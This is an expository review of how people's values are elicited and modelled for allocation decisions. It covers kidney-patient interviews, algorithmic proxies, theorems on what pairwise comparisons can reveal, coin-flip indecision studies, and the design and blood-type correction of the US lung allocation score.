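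Participants also had different reasons for counting heavy drinking against a patient. Some thought heavy drinkers might not look after a new kidney, while others held patients responsible for damage they had been warned about. A patient who has been sober for ten years should lose little or no priority on the first view, but may lose a lot on the second. If a survey lists only drinks per day before diagnosis, both groups can give identical answers, and the hospital can't use a model fitted to those answers to decide how much priority the sober patient should get.

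### Changes of mind and doubts

Four participants changed their opinion of a feature during the interview. Two did so when the interviewer asked why dependants should or shouldn't matter. Another had ruled out work hours at the start, then struggled with them in the second pair, "even though I said that shouldn't matter", because being able to work seemed a sign of a good quality of life.

Six participants were unsure of their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients could change their choice. Others assumed the missing details. The participant who chose patient A in the third pair because A had a dependant imagined a child, who would be a young adult by the end of the extra 10 years. The profile did not give the dependant's age, although Boerstler and colleagues had specified elderly dependants in the original version of this pair. If the same participant pictured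 an elderly parent on another day, the answer might well change, and the data would show an unexplained reversal.

One participant picked B in the third pair on years of life "in a spot of indecisiveness", which the recorded choice alone would not show.

### What participants wanted from a computer

At the end, the interviewer asked whether AI could help with these decisions. Thirteen participants thought it could be useful, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. They suggested it could filter patients by criteria people had set in advance, or apply a strategy medical experts had chosen. Several insisted that a person make the final decision.

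Some participants' hopes conflict with the usual method of building such a system, which is to train a model to predict people's choices. Three participants worried about their own biases, such as favouring patients with dependants because they were parents themselves, and imagined that a computer would be more objective. A model trained on their choices would learn those biases too. Another participant worried that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might rank priorities differently from her. A model that accurately predicted her choices would suit her better than the other three, but only if it also followed her reasoning.

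The approval figures are probably a little high, because the participants had signed up for an online interview and the interviewer told them at the start that the project was exploring how AI could help.

### Models that stand in for people

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) studied the process from the developers' perspective. They reviewed 80 research papers on AI projects that had used participatory methods and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors for 45 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees worked in universities, companies, a non-profit and the public sector.

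Most of the projects gave stakeholders a small role. All 80 let them shape the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model, for example its features or objective. Only 18 consulted the same people more than once, and none let stakeholders decide against using AI.

Interviewees said they wanted to do more but lacked time and money, so they relied on substitutes. Some projects asked teachers to speak for children or employees to speak for customers. Others used models of people's preferences to predict their votes, as in virtual democracy. Delgado and colleagues call such a model an algorithmic proxy. Using one means assuming that its predictions are as good as the preferences themselves.

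One interviewee, an academic who had worked on a system for allocating resources, defended the use of proxies with the common argument that people can't vote on every decision, and added that the organisation had only about a minute for each one. The interviewee also regretted that the project had recruited the people who were easiest to reach and left out those it was most meant to benefit. A model can therefore stand in for a staff member who is already standing in for a client.

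Someone at a meeting can also hear an objection and reconsider, but their proxy will keep voting as it did on the day it was trained. Delgado and colleagues call this problem "stale modeling". In the resource allocation project, it began before the model was finished. Many stakeholders had very different priorities by the end of the elicitation, and the interviewee compared modelling them to "trying to hit a moving target". A person might begin by wanting resources close to home, then wonder during the comparisons whether poverty and income should matter too, since other people might care about them.

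### Whether the questions distort values or help people form them

The comparisons may have prompted participants to consider factors they would not have thought of themselves. A question that lists a poverty rate suggests that somebody thinks poverty should count, and a participant who knows that researchers will read the answers may not want to look selfish.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In one dataset, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two requests with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings were more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

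A person's answers can change even while their goal stays the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare clips of a simple driving game with fixed scoring. They trained some participants to judge a clip by the points it earned and others by how far the driving fell short of the best possible. Participants' choices moved towards the standard they had learned, so a change in someone's answers is weak evidence that their values have changed.

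But the stakeholders may also have been thinking properly about the problem for the first time. Lee and colleagues designed the Pittsburgh sessions to encourage something close to what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their principles and their judgments about cases until the two are consistent. On this view, someone who wanted food delivered nearby and then noticed that other neighbourhoods were poorer has learned something, so their later answers are a better guide than their first ones.

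*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes preferences that change through learning or reasoning, which become better informed, from those that change through drift or a personal transformation, which merely become different.

One case from the kidney interviews could support either side. The participants who ignored waits of under five years took that threshold from the interviewer's briefing. They were using a relevant fact, as reflective equilibrium requires. But if the briefing had given the share of patients who survive three years, the threshold might have been three years.

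Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tried to build reflection into the process. A chatbot guessed which features a person was using to judge an agent's behaviour, suggested others, and asked the person to respond. Across two studies with 30 participants in total, models that used these conversations were 9–12% more accurate than models without the reflective part. The conversations were therefore useful for prediction, but the gain in accuracy doesn't show that they improved anyone's values, because participants labelled the test cases after the conversation, which could have influenced their labels, and because the models had more information about each person.

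An experiment designed for the purpose could separate the two explanations.

| Test | Result if people are forming considered values | Result if the questions are distorting them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start two randomly chosen groups on different cases | Both groups end with similar priorities | Final priorities depend on the opening cases |
| List a feature that nobody has reason to care about | It gets almost no weight | It gains weight because it is on the list |
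| Ask again months later in a different format | The new priorities last | They fade or change with the format |
| Show people their first and last answers | They can name what they had overlooked, and keep the change | They can't explain the change, or they reverse it |

The last test resembles what *Constructive Alignment* (2026) calls reflective endorsement, where a person still supports a change when looking back on it. This is weak evidence by itself, because a person might also approve of a change that came from the questions distorting their values. The first test is stronger because it doesn't depend on people's accounts of themselves, but it isn't conclusive either. Both groups could converge because the same list of features had influenced them in the same way, so the irrelevant feature is worth adding.

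The interviewee's account of the resource allocation project can't settle the matter. Delgado and colleagues kept their interviewees anonymous, so readers can't compare the account with the project's data or tell whether it overlaps with a published study. Colleagues of the interviewee ran the sessions, and the interviewee said of the participants, "I hardly got to talk to them at all".

An organisation in this position still has to choose which answers to use. It could at least fit separate models to a person's early and late answers, as Boerstler and colleagues did with whole sessions, and ask the person about any shift it finds.

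### How far to trust a stated reason

Interviews reveal people's thresholds and doubts, the details they imagined, and the purpose behind the weight they give a factor. A list of choices doesn't record any of these directly. But people can be wrong about why they chose something, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't compare the reasons participants gave with considerations they left unspoken.

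One of their own examples suggests the problem is real. A participant said that waiting time counted for more in the third pair than in the second because the patients in the third were closer on dependants and on years of life. But the patients differed by one dependant in both pairs, and by 10 years of life in the third pair compared with 5 in the second. The participant may have misremembered the second pair, or settled on waiting time first and looked for a reason afterwards.

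Stated reasons seem to contain some real information. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) fitted preference models to people's choices. After each choice, they showed people in plain words what the model would infer from it and let them correct the inferences. In experiments on moral dilemmas (450 participants) and films (449), these corrections improved predictions of choices not used to fit the models. If the reasons had been pure invention, they should not have helped, though part of the gain could come from people trying to stay consistent with what they had just said about themselves.

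The interview samples are too small to show how common any pattern is. Half of 20 Prolific users relied on thresholds or similar rules, but the share among transplant surgeons could be very different. These users also leaned liberal, and each judged only three pairs. In the practitioner study, Delgado and colleagues interviewed only people who had built or studied the systems, and 11 of the 23 they invited did not take part. They recommend that later work also interview the stakeholders, who could say whether they had changed their minds and whether they wanted a model to vote for them.

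## Mathematical results on what pairwise comparisons can reveal

Asking people more questions often helps an organisation that doubts its model, but Flanigan and Si proved that it can't help with some values. A person can honestly answer every possible question about single cases, any number of times, and still not reveal what they care about most.

### Preferences about a whole rule

A Bradley-Terry model scores the options in one case at a time, whereas Flanigan and Si model preferences over complete decision rules. In their model, a person has several priorities, each of which ranks all possible rules from best to worst. One priority might favour rules that save the most people, another might favour rules that protect the person's family, and a third might favour rules that share harm fairly between groups. Each priority has a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

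A pairwise comparison concerns one case, so the person has to work out what each priority implies there. Suppose a benefit can go to group 1 or group 2. Take any rule, keep its decisions in all other cases, and compare two versions of it:

gap = u(rule, with group 1 chosen here) − u(same rule, with group 2 chosen here)

Here u measures how well a rule satisfies the priority. A priority is perfectly separable if the gap is the same whatever the rule does in other cases. Saving the most people is an example, because the larger group stays larger whatever happens in other cases. A priority is inseparable if the gap favours group 1 under some rules and group 2 under others. The person doesn't know what the rule will do in other cases, so in the model they combine the gaps across all possible rules, for example by averaging.

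Flanigan and Si proved that, with the usual logistic noise, their model reduces to Bradley-Terry under two conditions. Every priority must be perfectly separable, and the person must always be able to choose, no matter how evenly matched the options are. The researchers then dropped each condition in turn.

### An even split that single cases cannot reveal

Suppose there are only two cases, equally common, and in each a benefit goes to group 1 or group 2. A person mainly wants each group to get one benefit (weight 0.9), but also slightly favours group 1 (weight 0.1), perhaps because a relative belongs to it.

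| Rule | Even split | Favouring group 1 | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both benefits to group 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Case 1 to group 1, case 2 to group 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Case 1 to group 2, case 2 to group 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both benefits to group 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a person cares only about an even split, case 1 should go to group 1 when case 2 goes to group 2, and the gap is +1. When case 2 goes to group 1, the gap is −1. Each gap occurs under half of the possible rules, so the person has no preference about case 1, and the same reasoning applies to case 2. A learner that sees only these answers scores the groups equally in both cases, so it rates the even split no better than giving everything to one group.

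With the slight preference for group 1 included, the answers favour group 1 in both cases, so the learned rule gives group 1 both benefits. That rule is worth 0.10 to this person, whereas an even split would be worth 0.95, yet the fitted model would still match the answers perfectly.

The theorem covers every priority that is perfectly inseparable, meaning that the gap is +δ for half of the possible rules and −δ for the other half, for some fixed δ. Deleting all such priorities and scaling up the remaining weights to add up to 1 would change only how noisy the answers to single-case questions are. The noise doesn't reveal how much weight these priorities had, because it could just as well mean that the person answers erratically. The weight on a perfectly inseparable priority could therefore be anything from 0 up to almost 1, even with unlimited data and whatever the method of analysis.

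The result also holds for more than two cases. If ten benefits go to the same two groups, a rule can allocate the other nine in 512 ways. Group 1 gets fewer of those nine than group 2 in 256 of the ways and more in the other 256, so the reasons cancel again.

Priorities that don't cancel exactly affect the answers, but a standard learner can still infer the wrong rule from those answers. Suppose the person wants group 1 to get 60% of the benefits, and scores a rule by −2 × (group 1's share − 0.6)². With two benefits, an even split scores −0.02, giving both to group 1 scores −0.32, and giving both to group 2 scores −0.72. In case 1, choosing group 1 gains 0.70 if the other benefit goes to group 2 and loses 0.30 if it goes to group 1. The average is a gain of 0.20, so the person leans towards group 1. The same is true in case 2. The learner again gives both benefits to group 1, although this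 person would prefer an even split.

### How far the theorem reaches

The proof assumes that people consider every rule the system might follow equally. Someone answering a survey may instead assume that current practice will continue. If group 1 usually loses out now, a person who wants an even split will pick group 1. Their answers then contain some information, but a Bradley-Terry model would represent it as a preference for group 1.

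The theorem also covers only questions about one case at a time. The preference is revealed immediately by a question that shows both cases together and asks whether each group should get one benefit or group 1 should get both. A feature that records past decisions can also help, as the time since the last donation did in Pittsburgh, but only with the kind of balance it records. No feature in the Pittsburgh questions recorded how much each racial group had received.

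It is much less clear how many people have inseparable priorities. Flanigan and Si show that several familiar ideas of fairness can be perfectly inseparable, including an even split, proportional shares and equal treatment. Equal treatment means that if two patients differ only in a protected characteristic, and each competes with the same third patient, a rule should favour both of them or neither. They cite studies showing that people care about fair shares and fair procedures, but those studies don't measure how many stakeholders in a particular decision hold such priorities, or how much weight they give them.

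Held-out accuracy can't show whether inseparable priorities matter in practice either, because a model that misses them can predict single choices just as well. A better test would be to fit a model to people's answers, show them every decision it would make in a year, and ask whether they accept each decision and whether they would change the overall pattern. If many people accepted each decision but rejected the pattern, inseparable priorities would be a practical problem. The theorem would matter less for that application if few people did.

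### Conflict and indifference

Flanigan and Si then assume that all priorities are separable but allow people to be undecided. Their model adds up the weighted reasons for each option separately, giving totals s⁺ for option A and s⁻ for option B.

- The person is indifferent if s⁺ + s⁻ is below a threshold, so that little is at stake either way.
- The person is in conflict if the total is above that threshold but the difference between s⁺ and s⁻ is too small a share of it.
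- Otherwise the person prefers the option with the larger total.

For example, suppose someone gives equal weight to waiting time and years of life gained, both measured from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the threshold for the total is 0.25 and the smallest share that allows a choice is 25%.

| Lead on each feature | s⁺ | s⁻ | Total | Difference | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A by 0.9 on waiting, B by 0.8 on years | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | conflict |
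| A by 0.1 on waiting, no lead on years | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | indifference |

A Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two options' scores, so it treats any two pairs with the same difference identically. A person might find the choice in one pair agonising and not care about the other.

To see whether people feel this way, Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts of Keswani and colleagues' 20 interviews about kidney patients for statements of difficulty, changes of mind, back-and-forth reasoning, hedging and discomfort. Eighteen participants showed at least one of these signs, and eight showed them in at least two of their three comparisons. The count is probably too high, since it includes phrases like "I guess", which people also use when they are fairly sure. Because it measures only indecision, it does not show whether anyone's priorities were inseparable.

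### What people do when they may flip a coin

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people don't have to choose. They showed two groups 15 pairs of invented kidney patients. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient from each pair, while the 62 in the other could also choose to flip a coin.

| | Forced to choose | Coin allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
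| Answers for the more popular patient | 751 | 581 |
| Answers for the less popular patient | 149 | 74 |
| Coin flips | not available | 275 |

People who had to choose between two patients picked the more popular one 83% of the time. When people could also answer with a coin flip, the figure was 77% if the flips were split evenly between the patients and 89% if they were left out. If a coin flip meant that the patients were equal, the even split should have given roughly 83%. McElfresh and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that either way of handling the flips gives results equivalent to forced answers (p < 0.01), although their test seems to treat all answers as independent when each person gave 15.

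The totals also suggest that people who would have flipped a coin tend to choose the more popular patient when forced to pick. If the two groups were alike, and the coin option changed only the answers of those who used it, these people chose that patient about 71% of the time, well above the 50% expected from random choice.

On one question about which patient should get a kidney, 35 of the 62 people who were allowed to flip a coin did so, yet 54 of the 60 who had to choose picked the same patient. McElfresh and colleagues describe a similar pattern for two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four: most people would rather flip a coin, but when forced to choose, they overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker. In a model fitted to the forced answers, a difference of one drink a week would almost always decide who gets the kidney.

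The researchers then tried to find out why people are undecided. They used random utility models in which flipping the coin has a score of its own. In one version, a person flips when the patients seem about equally deserving. If d is A's lead over B and λ is the person's readiness to flip, then

P(flip) = e^λ / (e^d + e^−d + e^λ)

With λ = 1, this person flips a coin 58% of the time when the patients are equal and 27% of the time when d is 2. In other versions of the model, people flip when both patients are appealing, when neither is, when one is far more deserving, or when neither is better on every feature. McElfresh and colleagues fitted each version to 20 answers per person and tested it on another 20.

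| Model | Share best described, coin allowed | Share best described, forced to choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flips when patients are about equal | 27% | 20% |
| Flips when one is far more deserving | 10% | 23% |
| Flips when both are appealing | 21% | 1% |
| Flips when neither is appealing | 8% | 1% |
| Flips unless one is better on every feature | 0% | 2% |
| Standard logistic model | 5% | 3% |
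| Random answers | 1% | 5% |
| Neural network | 28% | 46% |

The coin-allowed column covers the 106 people who flipped at least once. No single reason for indecision fits most of them. The neural network was often the best model, but for the typical person in this group it predicted new answers slightly worse than random guessing.

The differences between the other models are also small. When people could flip, the "about equal" model typically gave their actual answers a probability of about 43%, compared with 41% for the standard model. Among people forced to choose, the "about equal" and "far more deserving" models had the same median score, though they are based on opposite reasons for being undecided. It therefore seems hard to tell from forced answers why a person hesitates. Both models also did better than the standard one in that group, but this may be partly because of how the models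 were fitted. The researchers limited every weight to between −1 and 1, and both formulas in effect double the difference between the patients, which lets them describe people who answer more consistently.

### The cost of forcing an answer

Flanigan and Si estimated how much harm forced answers do by simulating people whose true weights they knew. Each case had five candidates with five features. The learner assumed a Bradley-Terry model, and the simulated people followed it except when they were in conflict or indifferent, when they answered in one of three ways. The table gives the resulting loss as a share of the difference in value between the best and worst candidates.

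| How undecided people answer | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.5% | 21% |
| By the most important feature that clearly favours one candidate | 1.1% | 17% |
| For the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small because most cases have a fairly clear winner, which slightly wrong weights still rank first. The errors in the weights were larger, at 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. In 38 of 40 simulations, people who relied on their most important feature made it look even more important. An organisation that only wants good decisions on average could tolerate these errors, but one that publishes the weights as a statement of its stakeholders' values would be misreporting those values.

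Random answers did the least damage on average, but McElfresh and colleagues' data suggest that undecided people don't answer at random. The patterns in the other two rows may be more realistic, although nobody has shown that people follow either one.

### Letting people say they are undecided

A learner can get more information from an undecided answer than from a choice. In the conflict example above, suppose the learner doesn't know the weight on waiting time. If the person must choose and picks A, the weight is above 0.47, assuming no errors, which leaves about half of the possible range. If they report conflict, the weight is between 0.35 and 0.60, which leaves a quarter.

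In Flanigan and Si's simulations, the learner needed far fewer questions when it picked each one to be as informative as possible. With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used reports of indecision came close to the true weights after about 25 questions. Its decisions then lost an average of 0.03% of the available value. A learner that forced a choice lost 1.2%, even though its simulated people answered exactly according to the Bradley-Terry model, and one that discarded undecided answers lost 1.8%. Asking people whether they were in conflict or indifferent made almost no difference to learning speed, so a single "undecided" button would be enough. Forced choices did better when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about nearly everything.

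Real savings will probably be smaller, because the simulated people reported their indecision accurately and the noise in the model never affected whether they recognised their indifference. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people may press the button to avoid thinking, and that the benefit may shrink if the questions are chosen at random. An organisation could still offer the button with little effort, but it would have to decide what its system does when most people press it.

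### Asking for priorities directly

Reports of indecision don't reveal inseparable priorities. To identify these, Flanigan and Si propose priority-aware learning, which begins by asking people to describe in their own words how the rule should and shouldn't behave. The learner turns each priority into a formula and then uses comparisons to estimate the weights. It also asks people to explain their answers. If an explanation reveals a new priority, the learner adds it and reinterprets the earlier answers.

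This would help with the person who wanted group 1 to get 60% of the benefits. A learner that accounted for this target could attribute the lean towards group 1 in each single case to the target, rather than conclude that group 1 should get everything. It would not be enough for the person who wanted an even split, because knowing that the priority exists doesn't reveal its weight. The learner would also need questions about several cases at once.

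Translating words into formulas is the hardest step. "Save as many people as possible" could mean a rule that does so in most cases, or one that must do so in every case. Flanigan and Si accept that the person may not know which they mean, and suggest that the learner keep several versions of the rule and ask more questions when the versions would lead to different decisions. They have not tried the method with people. The kidney interviews suggest that many people could name some of their priorities, but that their explanations don't always match their choices.

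### Letting participants choose the objective

Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, study a narrower version of the same idea. A designer divides goods among people and would normally maximise the total benefit, counting only what each person receives. The researchers also let people say how much they dislike inequality. Each person's value for an allocation becomes

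vᵢ = uᵢ − αᵢ × (average amount by which others are ahead) − βᵢ × (average amount by which others are behind)

where uᵢ is the person's own benefit, and αᵢ and βᵢ measure how much they mind being worse off and better off than others. The averages are over everyone else, with zero for anyone who is not ahead or not behind. The designer then maximises the total of these values.

Suppose two people can share one good. The first would get a benefit of 1 from having all of it, and both have α = β = 0.1. If the designer maximises total benefit, the first person gets everything. Under the new objective, the division depends on how much the second person would benefit.

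| Second person's benefit from the whole good | First person's new share | Fall in total benefit | Rise in total value, counting inequality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 41% | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 44% | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 49% | 0.03 | 0.17 |

Welfare cannot rise if the designer measures it by total benefit, because the original allocation already maximised that, and it cannot fall if the designer measures it by total value. Sharing reduces total benefit only slightly when people would benefit about equally from the good, and reduces it more when their benefits differ but not by enough to rule out sharing.

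Shirali and colleagues proved that the fall in total benefit grows at most in proportion to how strongly people dislike inequality, and that this limit doesn't rise with the number of people. The gain can be any number of times larger than the loss. One person can still lose a great deal, though. If ten people would benefit almost equally, the one who would benefit slightly more originally gets nearly everything and may end up with about a tenth. The researchers suggest that when someone loses this much, the problem may lie in the original allocation.

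These results are mathematical and include no data from participants. The method also asks people to state α and β as numbers, which may be as hard to do reliably as rating importance directly. The designer still chooses which objectives people can express and how to add them up. Someone who thinks the neediest should come first, however much worse off this leaves everyone else, could not express that view with these two numbers.

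People who expect to gain from a more equal split may also have a reason to exaggerate their dislike of inequality. Shirali and colleagues note that a designer who can charge people for what they receive can set the payments so that people do best by answering honestly. A food bank or a transplant service could not charge people this way.

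## US lung allocation, from a survey of values to a working score

Most of the models described so far ranked invented patients or were run on records of past donations. In the United States, a score developed partly from a survey of values has ranked real patients waiting for lungs since March 2023. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national body that writes the rules for allocating donor organs, gives each patient up to 100 points whenever lungs become available. The patient with the most points gets the first offer.

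The earlier rules sorted patients into categories with hard boundaries, so a patient just inside a circle around the donor's hospital could come before a sicker one just outside it. Under the new approach, which the network calls continuous distribution, a patient slightly farther from the donor's hospital gets only slightly fewer points.

Each attribute needs a rating scale, which turns a patient's data into a number from 0 to 1, and a weight, which is the most points the attribute can contribute. Multiplying that number by the weight gives the patient's points for the attribute. The network's Lung Transplantation Committee, made up mostly of specialists, built the rating scales and asked the public for help with the weights.

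### Turning ratings of importance into weights

*Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports the results of that survey, which used Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process. In this method, people compare pairs of attributes rather than pairs of patients. For each pair, they say which attribute should matter more and by how much, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

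Suppose someone rates urgency 2 against survival after the transplant, survival 3 against efficiency, and urgency 4 against efficiency. Each rating goes into a matrix, with its reciprocal in the opposite cell.

| | Urgency | Survival | Efficiency | Geometric mean of the row | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
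| Efficiency | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

The geometric mean here is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together. Each weight is a geometric mean divided by the sum of the means, 3.58. Saaty's own method takes the weights from the matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives the same answer when there are three attributes.

The ratings are slightly inconsistent. If urgency is twice as important as survival, and survival is three times as important as efficiency, urgency should be six times as important as efficiency, but the person said four. The matrix's largest eigenvalue measures this inconsistency. It equals the number of attributes when the ratings are perfectly consistent, and here it is 3.018. The consistency index is (3.018 − 3) / (3 − 1), or 0.009. Dividing this by 0.58, Saaty's average index for randomly filled matrices of this size, gives a consistency ratio of 0.016.

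Saaty's rule of thumb is that ratios up to 0.10 are acceptable. If the person had instead called efficiency twice as important as urgency, the three answers would have been circular and the ratio would have been 0.63. An analyst would ask the person to reconsider.

This check compares a person's answers only with one another, so someone can pass it with weights they would reject if they saw the effects. It also doesn't solve the problem of ranges that Fischer studied, because a person can give urgency a rating of 4 against efficiency without specifying how many days of life or how many miles are at stake.

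### The answers of 196 people

The survey ran from August to early October 2020, and 196 people took part. Professionals at transplant hospitals made up 44% and patients, a group that included recipients' relatives, made up 31%. People who finished in one sitting took eight minutes on average. They compared every pair of the six attributes, 15 in all, and answered one more question that divided efficiency into two parts, so each comparison took about half a minute.

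Because hospital professionals were the largest group, Alcorn also gives results that weight six groups equally. The table below shows these results and the committee's own answers. It also shows the weights implicit in the existing policy, which RTI International, a research firm, estimated from records of past matches.

| Attribute | Existing policy | Committee, 2020 | Community, 2020 | Score used from March 2023 |
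| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgency (expected survival without a transplant) | 7% | 27% | 18% | 25 |
| Survival after a transplant | 3% | 10% | 19% | 25 |
| Biology that makes a patient hard to match | 5% | 19% | 18% | 15 |
| Being under 18 | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20 |
| Having once donated an organ | – | 9% | 11% | 5 |
| Efficiency (being close to the donor) | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10 |

The committee's weight on biology must be 19%, not the 10% printed in Alcorn. With 10%, the column adds up to only 91%, and the weights on biology, children and past donors don't add up to the 54% that the same document gives for equity, which comprises those three.

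Much of the apparent gap between policy and values comes from the range of distances behind the 81% weight for distance. The firm compared a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, further than anyone would normally send lungs. Alcorn reports that with more realistic distances, distance still had the largest weight, but it was far below 81%. The survey's scale also limited what people could say. No single answer could express a ratio above 9 to 1, while the estimate for existing policy gave distance 27 times the weight of survival after a transplant.

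The groups disagreed most clearly about urgency, which only the hospital professionals ranked first. When existing policy weighed just urgency and survival after a transplant, it gave them 67% and 33%. The general public nearly reversed those weights, giving urgency 36% and survival 64%. Hospital professionals were closest to the policy, giving urgency 56% and survival 44%.

The question defined survival as living for at least one year after the transplant, although many people's comments were about longer survival. According to minutes from October 2020 (OPTN, 2020), the committee chair thought that living one year was almost a given and so did little to distinguish patients. Members said they had answered with one year in mind and would have answered differently about long-term survival. The committee's 10% and the community's 19% may therefore differ partly because the two groups read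 the question differently.

### What the percentages meant in miles

At that meeting, staff translated the weights into exchange rates, meaning how many extra nautical miles each advantage would offset. The rates for days of survival apply to distances long enough to need a flight.

| Advantage | Existing policy | Committee's answers | Community's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One day less expected survival without a transplant | 1.2 | 47 | 27 |
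| One day more expected survival after a transplant | 0.6 | 17 | 30 |
| Blood type O rather than AB | no such priority | 1,985 | 1,645 |
| Antibodies against 99.99% of donors rather than none | no such priority | 3,960 | 3,275 |

Being under 18 outweighed any distance in the country. One member found the rates unsettling and said they would have answered differently if the comparisons had included numbers. Another wanted to show the rates to the public, so that people could compare their preferences with what they would really be willing to do.

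Staff had considered a discrete choice experiment, which would have shown people detailed cases, but thought it worked less well with patients. The survey did not seem easy for patients either, as a member reported that some found it stressful and felt they were playing God. When a member asked whether fewer than 200 people could represent the community, staff replied that this was not an opinion poll and that informed opinions mattered more than numbers. That is a reasonable defence of a small sample, but one committee member was surprised by what their own answers meant, which makes it harder to call the answers informed.

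### Who set the final weights

The survey was only one input to the weights. The committee also used the law, its own judgment and computer simulations by the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses national transplant data. The simulations compared weights of 10, 15 and 20 for efficiency, and weighted urgency either the same as survival or twice as heavily. The version that took effect on 9 March 2023 gave efficiency a weight of 10 and weighted urgency and survival equally.

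The final score gave efficiency the same weight as the community had. Survival after a transplant got 25 points, more than either group's answers implied, but the score measures survival over five years, while the survey had asked about one year. Past donors got about half the weight that people had given them. These changes are not necessarily mistakes, since the committee had simulated results that the public could not see. But the committee chose the final weights, and nobody could have calculated them from the survey.

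The first results were mostly good. The OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* reports that lung transplants rose by 15.9% over three months, and that the number of patients removed from the list because they had died or become too sick fell from 52 to 30. A later review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), also reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

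### The blood type error

Patients with type O blood can accept only type O lungs, while type AB patients can accept lungs from anyone. About half of donors and about half of waiting patients are type O. The old rules generally put patients with the donor's exact blood type first, which kept most type O lungs for type O patients. The new score dropped this priority so that a very sick patient with another blood type could outrank a healthier type O patient. It gave type O patients some points to compensate.

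Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, sets out how few points that was. Blood type had a weight of 5, and the rating scale was

rating = (100^p − 1) / 99

where p is the share of donors whose blood type rules them out for the patient. For type O, p is 0.50, so the rating is 0.091 and the patient gets 0.455 points. The committee used the same steep curve for antibodies and height, because it wanted to give the largest boost to the patients who are hardest to match. A patient with antibodies against nearly every donor could get almost all of the 5 points for antibodies. But no blood type rules out more than about half of donors, so nobody could get more than 0.455 of the 5 points for blood type.

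The published weights didn't show this, because blood type, antibodies and height each had a weight of 5. In the 2020 exchange rates, being type O was worth half as much as having antibodies against 99.99% of donors, but with the steep curve it was worth only 9% as much. So the weights can reflect people's answers while the rating scale removes most of their effect.

The committee had considered giving type O patients more points but decided against it because the registry's 2021 simulations predicted that their transplant rate would rise under every version of the score, so extra points seemed unfair to everyone else. But the simulator let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. Simulated type O patients could receive type A lungs, which gave them about twice as many possible donors as real type O patients had. The live system screened blood types correctly, so the error put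 no patient at risk of receiving incompatible lungs, but it led the committee to conclude that the score needed no correction.

### How the error came to light

The committee had included transplants by blood type in its monitoring plan, and in July 2023 it received the figures for the first three months.

| | Three months before | Three months after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transplants to type O patients | 308 | 276 |
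| Type O patients' share of transplants | 45.8% | 35.4% |
| Share of type O lungs that went to type O patients | 86.3% | 67.5% |

The fall from 308 to 276 could easily be due to chance. If transplants happen independently at a steady rate, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about √(308 + 276), or 24. The fall of 32 is 1.3 standard deviations, and a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur about one time in five even if the underlying rate stayed the same.

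The number of transplants for type O patients was much harder to reconcile with the forecast. The simulations had predicted a gain for these patients, and total transplants had risen by 15.9%, so even an unchanged share would have meant about 357 transplants for them. Their share instead fell by about four standard deviations, far too much to attribute to chance. The count alone would have given little reason to act, but its conflict with the prediction led the registry's staff to examine their simulator, where they found the error.

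Other figures suggested that type O patients were losing out. Their median wait grew while everyone else's shrank. They were no sicker than other patients when they joined the list, but sicker by the time they got a transplant. Hospitals also asked for exceptions to the calculated score for 120 registrations, up from 38 under the old rules. The rule change explains some of the increase, because a patient could now have exceptions for several attributes, but doctors may also have seen that the scores were wrong for their patients.

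### The repair and its cost to other patients

The committee wanted to help type O patients without raising deaths overall or lengthening journeys too much. Raising the weight on blood type generally worked less well than keeping it at 5 and changing the rating scale, which sets how many of those points each blood type gets. Committee leaders compared 11 scales, and the committee chose one that gives type O the full 5 points, type B 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none. It rejected a straight-line scale, which would have given types A and B more points, because the estimated median distance was 467 nautical miles, compared with 409 for the chosen scale.

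This time two kinds of analysis supported the decision. A team associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology corrected an older version of the simulator, and the registry re-ranked real matches from the previous months using the new points. Re-ranking assumes that hospitals accept lungs at the same place in the queue as before, so it can't predict changes in behaviour, but it doesn't rely on the simulator. The public had two weeks to comment, and the new points took effect on 27 September 2023, less than three months after the monitoring report.

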